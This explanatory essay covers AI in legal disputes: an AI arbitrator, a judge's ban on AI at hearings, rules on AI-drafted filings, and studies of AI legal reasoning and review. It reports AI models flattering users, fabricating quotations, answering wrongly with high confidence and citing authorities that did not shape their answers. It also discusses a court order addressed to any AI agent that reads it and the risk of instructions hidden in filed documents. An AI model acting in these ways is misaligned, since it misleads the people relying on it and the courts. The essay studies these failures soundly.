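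No one tested the AI allegation. On December 9, 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* because the court had no jurisdiction. The petition raised no question of federal law, and the award of zero dollars fell short of the $75,000 required for a federal court to hear a dispute between citizens of different states. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

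The uncited facts in the award resemble the errors in the Mississippi restraining order. The judge replaced that order the day after the state complained, but LaPaglia spent eight months in federal court without a ruling on whether his complaint was right.

With the AI arbitrator, he would have known from the start that AI was involved. He would also have had a weaker legal argument, because an arbitrator does not exceed her powers by using an AI draft when both sides agreed to its use. He could still have argued that the agreement promised human review and that the arbitrator signed without reviewing the draft. But he would have struggled to prove it, since the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. They may ask the association for copies of case documents, except those it considers privileged or confidential. A record of which exhibits the arbitrator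 opened and what she changed would help settle such a dispute, and the association could promise to give it to a court.

### The association's case

Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, was previously chief justice of Michigan, where she dealt with complaints that judges had overlooked evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. She told Feiner that most small and medium businesses in the United States cannot afford legal help and that a single dispute can ruin them. Without the service, many of these businesses would realistically get no hearing. The painter would pay $2,500 to pursue a claim of about $31,000, which she might well drop if she had to hire a lawyer and go to court.

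The association also argues that parties get a fuller hearing. Diana Didia, its chief information officer, says in the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that people get tired and work under time pressure, whereas an AI system can go through every line and check that an analysis is consistent. McCormack says parties like being asked whether the system has understood them, because it makes them feel heard.

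Feeling heard is a benefit, but it can also mislead people. The painter confirmed an accurate summary of her argument about the text messages, so she had good reason to expect the decision to address it.

### Consent and thin review

Critics first question whether consent will stay meaningful. It is currently more meaningful than in most arbitration, because the respondent has to agree after the claim arrives, even if the contract already names the association, whereas a customer like LaPaglia accepts arbitration by agreeing to an online store's terms. But according to Bloomberg Government, the association expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes, where companies usually write the contracts that individuals sign. The rules do not clearly prevent a company from putting consent to the AI arbitrator in its standard terms. The association could resolve this concern by requiring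 both sides to consent after a dispute begins.

Parties also cannot judge what they are agreeing to without knowing how often arbitrators change the drafts. Even if a human reviews every decision, the review could involve an hour reading the exhibits or only five minutes reading the summary.

The concern about thin review comes partly from how the service saves money. In an ordinary case the arbitrator may have to read hundreds of pages before she can start, but here she gets a short package that the parties have already checked. Reading all those pages anyway would remove much of the saving, but if she doesn't read them, she may not notice that the AI has ignored half of the painter's argument. Experiments can test whether arbitrators rely too much on drafts.

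The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an article defending the service, answers that arbitrators will be especially vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. This may be true of the first few dozen cases, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the same care after a thousand. Pipkin's *From Skeptic to Steward* offers better support. Pipkin, a construction lawyer who helped test the system during 2025, says the developers acted on the testers' criticism week after week. He is also on the panel of arbitrators who review the system's drafts, so he is not a neutral witness.

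The European Union treats some AI tools for arbitration as high-risk, but California's legislature went further. Its bill SB 574 would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*, which quotes that wording, predicted that the bill would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. The association opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) reports that the bill went to the governor at the end of August.

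The association's rules require the parties to agree that the AI will make a preliminary decision. This makes it harder for the association to argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they make every final decision themselves.

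## AI assistants used by lawyers and people without lawyers

On November 12, 2026, a lawyer in Illinois answered a federal judge's questions by typing into an AI tool on his phone and reading its answers aloud. On November 30 the judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, banned AI from oral arguments and trials in her courtroom. Most courts still allow AI in written filings if whoever signs them checks them. These rules protect the court and the other side from false citations, but they do much less for a person without a lawyer, who may have only an AI assistant to tell her that her case is weak.

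### The hearing before Judge Rosenstengel

Darren Huffman sued his former employer, U.S. Steel, for disability discrimination and retaliation. *Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court* (Agraz, 2026) reports that Huffman's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, sometimes took 20 to 30 seconds to answer a question. Applewhite first explained that he was writing notes into a "system" that "pulls up my record for me" (*Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, Wilkins, 2026). Judge Rosenstengel let him continue because she wanted accurate answers. When she asked whether he was using AI, he said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using AI.

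Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court, according to Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*. Her complaint was about this dependence, not about searching the record, and she saw no sign that he had considered whether the answers were accurate or served his client.

Judges ask questions at a hearing to find out what a case depends on. Suppose a judge asks whether a retaliation claim can survive if the manager never knew about the employee's complaint. A lawyer who knows the case might point to evidence that the manager did know, or might concede the point to protect a stronger one. If the lawyer reads out an AI answer instead, a follow-up question only gets another AI answer, and nobody in the room can explain why the first one was right. A careless concession could also damage the client's case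 before anyone has thought about it.

Rosenstengel did not sanction Applewhite. In the same ruling she granted summary judgment to U.S. Steel, ending Huffman's claims without a trial, but there is no evidence that the use of AI affected that result.

Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly, that his system worked offline with ten years of legal records, and that it made him a "better attorney". He has a point about retrieval, because a lawyer who can quickly find the right page of the evidence gives the other side something to check. U.S. Steel's lawyers also heard every answer and could respond, which parties cannot do when a judge uses AI in private.

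Under a US judge's new rule, lawyers and self-represented litigants may "under no circumstances" use AI when presenting an argument or during trial (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). The ban disadvantages self-represented litigants more, because lawyers can still rely on their training. A narrower rule could let people use AI to find documents but not to compose arguments, though it would be much harder to enforce because a judge cannot see what is on a litigant's screen.

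Rosenstengel also added a footnote for "any AI agent reading this order". According to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026), it asks AI systems to warn users who want legal analysis during a hearing that courts generally frown on this, and to refer them to the applicable rules and the judge. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), thinks it is unclear whether the note will affect any AI program. A model would have to come across the order, in training or in a search, and then follow it. Developers have good reason to stop models from following instructions they find in documents, because parties could hide instructions in theirs. The warning is sensible, and developers could build it into their systems directly.

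### What the rules for filings demand

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, spent much of 2026 considering rules for lawyers' use of AI. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (Civil Justice Council, 2026), states the aim of using AI to improve access to justice while maintaining confidence in the rule of law. The final report came out in October. *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (Local Government Lawyer) reports that the Council recommended no general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments or to name the tool. Lawyers would remain responsible for accuracy. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that a new practice direction, a set of procedural instructions from the courts, would clarify the duty to verify and the sanctions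 for misuse.

The Council's proposals would require more from witnesses, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A witness of fact would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. Experts would have to explain how AI contributed to their reports in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.

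This distinction between lawyers and witnesses makes sense. An opponent can check a legal argument against published cases without knowing who or what wrote it, but can't look up what a witness remembers, and so needs to know whether software supplied part of the testimony.

Connecticut's state judges require both lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Filers who fail to do so risk sanctions that could end the case, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports.

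New York's state bar association approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (New York State Bar Association, 2026) on October 31. One guideline covers the verification of AI-assisted work and another candour and accuracy in court submissions. A third groups disclosure with communication and consent, which are mainly duties to clients. The association is a voluntary professional body, so an opponent who wants a remedy must rely on the courts' own rules.

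| Rule | What it demands | What the opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| England, lawyers' arguments (proposed) | Verification | A named lawyer who is responsible for errors |
| England, witnesses of fact (proposed) | A declaration that AI did not shape the substance | A statement to test in cross-examination |
| England, experts (proposed) | Disclosure of how AI shaped the report | Details to question the expert about |
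| Connecticut | Verification, including by self-represented litigants | Grounds for sanctions if a citation is false |
| New York State Bar Association | Verification, as professional guidance | An argument that the lawyer was careless |

Some American judges go further. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025) mentions two federal judges who require certification about generative AI. Another judge's standing order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, bans AI from filings and requires both sides to tell the court if they discover that anyone has used it. In theory, this gives the opponent the most information, but it encourages people to hide their use of AI, as a ban in a judge's chambers does.

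The Fifth Circuit also considered requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recalls that the court received 13 comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate documents. The court dropped the proposal. An opponent would have learned very little from a certificate, since nearly everyone would have chosen the second option. Self-represented litigants might still have learned from it that AI output needs checking, which a lawyer should already know.

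### False citations and who pays for them

In *Fletcher*, the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a reply brief filed by Heather Hersh, a lawyer for the plaintiff. One of the quotations was supposedly from the brief of her opponent, the lender Bridgecrest, and made it appear to concede a point about its records. A reply is normally the last brief in an American appeal, so Bridgecrest would not ordinarily have had a chance to correct this in writing.

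When the court asked Hersh to explain, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly. The judges searched the free databases she named but could not find the quotations. They ordered her to pay $2,500 for failing to check the brief and for giving misleading answers.

Elrod notes that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than the invented cases of 2023. This matters most to people without lawyers. A tenant who looks up a case and finds that it exists may reasonably believe she has verified it. She has to search the judgment to catch a false quotation and understand it to catch a misdescribed ruling.

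By February 18, 2026, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed material fabricated by AI. Courts reject the excuse that the software was at fault. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court held that a government lawyer was responsible for the authorities he cited "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief".

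The penalties vary a lot. A federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500, partly because his fake citations could have misled an opponent who had no lawyer, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. News From The States reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed lawyers from a Mississippi case after they filed briefs without verifying the AI's work. One of them had testified that she did not know AI could invent sources. Removal also leaves the client looking for a new lawyer.

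The money also does not always go to the person who had to deal with the error. Hersh paid the court, but in *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), which Elrod cites, a self-represented litigant had to pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations. Compensating the opponent is fair in principle, since checking a fake case takes time whoever filed it. But a person without legal training is much less able to prevent the error, and if Connecticut carries out its threat to end the case, a tenant could lose a valid claim because of one bad citation. A court could first give self-represented litigants a week to correct or withdraw a doubtful citation, and keep the harsher penalties for those who ignore the warning or lie about the citation.

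### What an assistant owes its user

An assistant that gives legal advice should tell its user about the weak points of her case, any legal authority against her and how uncertain the advice is. A human lawyer has a similar duty to give candid advice. The user needs this information before she files anything, because afterwards she may have paid fees, missed a chance to settle or become liable for the other side's costs.

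People may not notice when legal advice comes from a language model instead of a lawyer. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. In the first, participants read legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model and rated how willing they were to act on it. Those who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. The second experiment again found a preference for the model's advice among participants who did not know the source. In the third, participants tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and scored 0.59 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

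The experiments measured participants' willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, so preferring the model's advice was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also had nothing at stake. But the results suggest that people choose legal advice partly by how it is written. The lawyers' answers were longer and used simpler language, and the model's more complex wording may have sounded more expert.

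Language models also tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of answers, and people like agreement. A tenant who asks "My landlord has clearly broken the law, hasn't he?" may get a more encouraging answer than one who asks "Do I have a case?" The risk is greater when both sides ask leading questions like this. According to a report described in Hilborne (2026), *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, litigants' use of AI could undermine efforts to calm family disputes. One plausible reason is that two separated parents can each describe the same argument to an assistant and both become more certain they are right.

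For the tenant with the mouldy apartment, useful advice before she sued might have read:

> Your lease requires written notice within 30 days. You found the mould on February 10 and emailed on March 4, which is 22 days, so you were in time. The main risk is that your landlord may argue that an email is not written notice. One appeal court in your state has accepted that argument in a case about a commercial lease. I don't know whether a court would apply that ruling to an apartment lease. A tenants' advice service could tell you how local judges treat this.

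The tenant can now look for a text in which the landlord agreed to receive complaints by email, or decide that the claim is too risky. Telling her only that she had met the deadline would have been accurate, but she would have first heard about the commercial lease case from the landlord's lawyer.

Companies have a commercial reason not to offer advice that presents counterarguments, because users who prefer confident answers may switch to another assistant. Developers would also have to train a model to present counterarguments reliably. But users who lose in court after confident advice are also unlikely to stay, and companies that sell to lawyers can market frankness as a feature.

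### What an assistant owes the other side

The opponent never agreed to rely on the assistant and isn't entitled to its advice, but has to answer whatever the user files. The assistant should therefore attach a source to every citation and factual claim, as an assistant in a judge's chambers should. In the tenant's claim, this would mean writing "I emailed the landlord on March 4 (Exhibit C, page 2)" instead of "I gave notice in time". The reference would also have helped the tenant, because the judge would have had the right date in front of him when his own assistant gave him the wrong one.

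Checking citations does not reveal a case that the user has left out. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct partly addresses this for lawyers. Under the rule, a lawyer must tell the court about a decision from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client, if the other side has not mentioned it. The duty covers law, not facts, so a lawyer does not generally have to volunteer a damaging email. It exists because a court that overlooks a binding decision may get the law wrong for everyone.

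The word "knowingly" connects this duty to the assistant's duty to its user. Once the assistant tells the lawyer about the adverse decision, the lawyer must disclose it. It would be unwise for a lawyer to choose a less thorough tool to avoid this, because the opponent's tool may find the case anyway, and lawyers must also be competent.

It is harder to say whether the same duty should bind a tool used by someone without a lawyer. The best argument for this is that the court needs to know the law whoever is arguing the case. If neither side has a lawyer, there may be nobody else to find the decision. The duty could fall on the company that makes the tool, which has more legal resources than the tenant.

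But the tenant may have no other adviser. If her assistant reported adverse cases to the court over her objection, she would have good reason to stop trusting it. Her landlord's lawyer could still decide which cases counted as "directly adverse" and argue that a case was different from this one. She could also lose her claim if the assistant wrongly treated the commercial lease decision as binding. Lawyers accept the duty to disclose adverse cases along with a licence, training and a regulator, and she has none of these.

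A better rule would let the tenant choose whether to disclose the decision. The assistant would tell her about it, explain that the judge or landlord will probably find it, and offer a paragraph she could include explaining why it should not apply to apartments. The assistant would refuse to write anything false, such as "no court has ever accepted this argument". If neither side has a lawyer, the court could search for missing authorities itself, with a tool like Westlaw's Judicial Analysis, and invite both sides to comment on what it finds.

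### Access to justice and the burden on courts

The American Arbitration Association's main argument for its AI arbitrator is that many businesses get no hearing because they cannot afford legal help. The same argument applies to individuals and their AI assistants. An assistant can explain a judgment, find the deadline for an appeal and rewrite a confused account so that it is readable. Rose (2026) reports in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* that an English High Court judge let litigants who had won without a lawyer recover the £1,488 they had paid to subscribe to an AI legal research tool. The amount is small compared with most lawyers' bills, though the ruling does not prove that the tool won them the case.

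In September 2026, a Florida appeal court warned that both lawyers and self-represented litigants can use AI to produce long, confusing documents that cause "delay, annoyance, and expense to the other side", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*. The lawyer whose filings prompted the warning denies using AI to write them, but her opponent had to read them either way.

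Suppose an assistant writes a tenant a 40-page claim with 12 arguments in ten minutes. Her landlord, who also has no lawyer, might need several days to answer it, because he cannot safely assume that any of the arguments is hopeless. If only two of the arguments are good, the judge may miss them among the other ten. An assistant that told the tenant which ten to drop would have been better for her, the landlord and the judge. Frank advice to the user is therefore one of the best protections for the opponent, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything.

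Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has also suggested a cruder measure, a strict limit on the number of pages litigants without lawyers can use to outline their case (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). This would once have been hard on people who struggle to write concisely, but AI is good at shortening text. The shortened claim could still omit something important, such as the March 4 email, so the assistant should list what it left out.

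The Civil Justice Council's review did not cover litigants without lawyers, but it recommended urgent work on guidance for them. There will be little evidence to base that guidance on. A review described in Jones (2026), *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, found that the justice system judges AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems. Courts can easily count extra pages and fake citations, but it is much harder to count the people who enforced a right they would otherwise have given up, or who dropped a hopeless claim after honest advice and never appeared in court.

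## Experiments on whether AI legal advice can be challenged

A person can successfully challenge AI legal advice only if a good argument would change it, it depends on the reasons it gives, and somebody notices that it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately. In their experiments, the newest language models followed legal rules more closely than judges did, and most models responded little to sympathy. Models also often cited a law or precedent that made no difference to their answer. Reviewers were more accurate with an assistant that quoted the pages it relied on. But researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which affected parties read right and wrong legal advice and decide which to challenge.

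### Which arguments change a model's decision

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave a language model an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal is based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without specifically directing his support towards them.

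The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Participants received a precedent that supported either the conviction or its reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was legally relevant, although judges were free to depart from it. The defendant's later conduct was supposed to be irrelevant.

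Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model differed most clearly from the judges when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the precedent had a significant effect on the model, but the defendant's character did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and the students behaved much more like the model.

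However, when the precedent favoured the defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction only about 22 percentage points less often, so it still upheld most of the convictions it should have reversed. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding decisions, perhaps because real appeal courts uphold most of them. Anyone appealing to such a model would be at a disadvantage even when precedent favoured them.

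The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it to consider sympathy, it often acknowledged the defendant's reconciliation work and then dismissed it. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should depart from a rule when it would have bad results. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for the rule it would have applied anyway.

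Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of these repeats the model again decided more like the students. In eight repeats the model read every document in full, and sympathy had an effect in four of those, once in the reverse direction. Sympathy had no effect when the model read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, as GPT-4o had. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed subtle cues about the defendant. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, in which those cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

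Because a war crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also replicated an experiment about a car accident. An injured passenger is owed $750,000 for pain, scarring and similar losses. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The judge must decide which state's law applies. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

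OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. But the judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% of them applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. They also avoided it more under the loose standard than under the fixed rule.

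The comparison probably makes the judges look worse than they were, because they had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also think South Dakota's standard may allow more than one answer, in which case some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion.

### What this means for a party who relies on fairness

Suppose the tenant really had reported the mould late, after 32 days instead of 30, because she was in hospital. A judge might excuse the two days. A model that behaves like GPT-5 would probably apply the deadline unless she pointed to a legal rule that excused her, such as one forgiving short delays that did not harm the landlord. A lawyer would know to look for such a rule, but someone representing herself is more likely to describe her illness and hope that it counts. An AI assistant of her own could help her turn her story into a legal argument.

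Strict rule-following also protects people a judge may dislike, such as a tenant who seems rude or a defendant like the man who mocked the tribunal, because only the law counts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran treat the model's resemblance to students as a sign that it was the worse judge, since few people would want students on the bench. But the experiment shows only that students and judges decide differently, not that the judges were wise to depart from precedent.

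Rule-following is a bigger problem for a party who argues that the rule itself is unjust. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the car accident experiment in 2017 and 2018. Posner and Saran report that 14 state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. In each state, someone had to persuade judges to take an argument against a clear rule seriously. Before the Kansas ruling, an AI memo that correctly stated "Kansas caps these damages at $250,000" would have given a judge no reason to look further.

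In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) expect similar trouble with open-ended terms such as "reasonableness" and with disputes that a tribunal must settle on fairness alone. They analysed what legal reasoning requires but did not test any models, so their paper suggests what researchers should test next.

The two experiments by Posner and Saran also did not test a challenge, because they varied what the model read before it decided and gave no party a chance to answer its draft. A model that ignores sympathetic facts in the file might still change its decision in response to a specific objection. It might also accept any objection, good or bad, given how readily these models agree with their users.

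### Are the stated reasons the ones that mattered?

Refuting the reason an AI gives for its legal advice achieves little if the advice depended on something else. Researchers usually cannot tell from a model's internal computations which factors produced a decision, so they change one thing in the input and compare the results. Under the test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it mentions a change that altered the decision and omits one that did not.

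For example, a researcher could add to the tenant's file that she has twice paid her rent late, which has no bearing on when she reported the mould.

| Effect of adding the late rent | The explanation mentions it | The explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | Faithful. She can object that it is irrelevant. | Unfaithful. She cannot see what counted against her. |
| The answer stays the same | Unfaithful. She may waste her effort on it. | Faithful. |

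Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a legal test of this kind on seven openly available models. They required each model to name the legal authority behind its answer, then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same. In one example, prison staff have read a detainee's medical correspondence. The model must decide in one version whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in the other whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100% of their answers, but changing the authority changed the answer much less consistently.

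| Material | What the researchers changed | Answers that changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases | The article or area of law in the question | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in the question | 43.3–50.0% |
| Excerpts from US judgments | The name of the cited case, replaced with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

These figures look worse than they are, because the right answer may be the same for both authorities, for instance if neither article was violated. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the right answers differed. For the confidentiality agreements there were 12 such cases per model, and the models changed their answer in 50.0 to 66.7% of them. In the remaining cases the models may still have considered the authority, because a model that did so but got one of the two questions wrong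 would also have given the same answer twice. The low figures for case names are even weaker evidence that the models ignored the authority, since a good lawyer could often work out the holding from the rest of the excerpt.

Some of the changes were noise. In a test on human rights cases with five of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8 to 23.3% of the answers, compared with 31.0 to 58.6% when the article changed. The study used only about 30 cases per model for each comparison. Its models are also far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026, but larger models did not consistently do better. The largest changed its answer in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases and 40.0% of the human rights cases.

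A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on the law it cites. Checks like the one on Wingate's orders, where a clerk prints every cited case, can confirm that a case exists and supports the proposition, but they can't show whether the conclusion would have been the same without it.

*Judge AI* contains similar evidence, although it was not designed to test explanations. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, the choice of precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions, yet it still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character had a significant effect on its answers, but its explanations never mentioned sympathy. They report that it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic,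 the reverse of the judges' pattern.

The human judges' explanations were no more revealing. None mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced the judges, and in three cases a judge's reasons pointed to the opposite of the result the judge had chosen. This supports the argument that it is a double standard to demand faithful reasons only from machines. But a researcher can repeatedly give a model the same file with one line changed, which is impossible with a judge. A court that kept the prompt, the documents and the exact version of the model could run this test in a real case. If a tenant suspected that her late rent had counted against her, the court could remove any mention of it from the file and see whether the assistant's answer changed.

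*RFEval* (2026), a general test of AI reasoning, inserts a different line of argument into a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's own reasoning or answer changes. If the reasoning changes but the answer stays the same without any justification, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

Researchers had identified this problem before these tests. According to Sadhu and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models could justify an answer without disclosing the part of the input that had led to it. Lanham and colleagues found in the same year that a model could reach an answer before writing the reasoning meant to support it.

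### Do readers catch the errors?

Readers can catch some errors without knowing what produced them, if they can check the advice against the evidence. The most relevant recent experiment concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who can notice a defective claim. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

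*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect such as an expired time limit should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% it should have required the creditor to correct its papers first.

The team then built an assistant that checks each case against a fixed list of legal requirements and highlights the quotation or table behind each recommendation. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. It helped most with requirements that involve a lot of searching, cutting errors by up to 62%.

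This is encouraging, but the students had more time than court staff do, and a fixed list of requirements is much easier to check than a free-form memo about a contested case. An average gain in accuracy can also hide over-reliance. If an assistant helps a reviewer avoid ten mistakes but causes her to make four new ones, she is more accurate overall, but four people may lose because she trusted it.

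Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because of earlier experiments on how people use AI recommendations. In several of these, published between 2021 and 2025, explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce this effect. An older experiment, which Nielsen and colleagues ran in 2024 with 206 law students, also supports showing the source. Highlighting passages in a legal complaint saved the students 30% of their time with no measured loss of quality, whereas an AI summary on its own improved neither speed nor quality. A highlighted exhibit would have helped the tenant's judge more, because he would have seen the landlord's name above the April 2 email.

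The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan. Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistan's trial courts, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only general training on technology and law. The third received only the general training. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before.

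The news story *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training reduced the proportion of inappropriate delegation to the assistant. Ash told the reporter that courts should have technical safeguards but also encourage judges "not to rely on it too much". Less inappropriate delegation is a good sign, but judges can still over-rely on the assistant for permitted tasks, as the tenant's judge did when he didn't check the result. Clearing a backlog also helps litigants only if the decisions are sound, which a count of finished cases doesn't measure.

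Errors are harder to catch when the advice sounds certain. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) measured how often three chatbots gave wrong answers about Indian law with high confidence. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied outdated versions of amended rules, while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A reader who used that rating to decide what to check would have missed many of the errors.

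John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how thoroughly they check AI output. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who never had rated themselves 2.8. The researchers infer that students often start checking only after a bad experience. But the difference could also arise because students who check more find more fabrications. In that case, some of the students who reported none had probably relied on fabricated citations without noticing.

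Experiments on over-reliance on AI also need a human comparison. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies in which judges working without AI were swayed by an initial number or favoured evidence that fitted what they already believed. A fair experiment would therefore give some judges a flawed memo labelled as AI output and others the same memo labelled as a clerk's work. Lay readers need a separate experiment, because those in which they preferred a language model's advice to a lawyer's did not test whether they could spot mistakes in the model's advice.

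### A formal definition of contestability

Anyone running such a trial needs to decide what counts as a justified challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (May 2026) proposes a mathematical definition for automated decisions such as loan approvals.

A lender wants to know something it can't observe yet, namely whether an applicant will repay. Let *y* be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. Her true details, *x*, give some true probability *p(x)* that she will repay, and the lender wants to approve anyone whose probability is above a threshold *t*. But it has only a model's estimate of that probability, *q*, and a record of her details, *x′*, which may contain mistakes. This gives three decisions to compare:

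- the decision that matches what would really happen, which is to approve if *y* = 1
- the decision that her true details justify, which is to approve if *p(x)* > *t*
- the actual decision, which is to approve if *q(x′)* > *t*.

The actual decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the first of these and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the second. Two weaker grades concern errors about similar people. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model would produce the wrong decision for someone whose details are close to hers. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its probability estimate is wrong for such a person.

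The paper proves that three common types of explanation can establish only the weaker grades, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. In one example, based on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help, so the applicant could fairly say that the model is flawed. But the flaw may be that it would approve the larger loan, in which case it was right to refuse the smaller one.

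The paper supports this argument with counterexamples and illustrations on loan data, but it includes no experiment with human participants. It therefore clarifies what a challenger would have to prove, but not how many people could prove it.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is a mistake in the recorded details. If software had decided the tenant's case, she could show that her notice was dated March 4 and that the software would reach the opposite result with that date. The paper therefore recommends letting people try out corrected details on the model. This kind of argument assumes that the model is otherwise sound, which an institution that relies on it can hardly deny.

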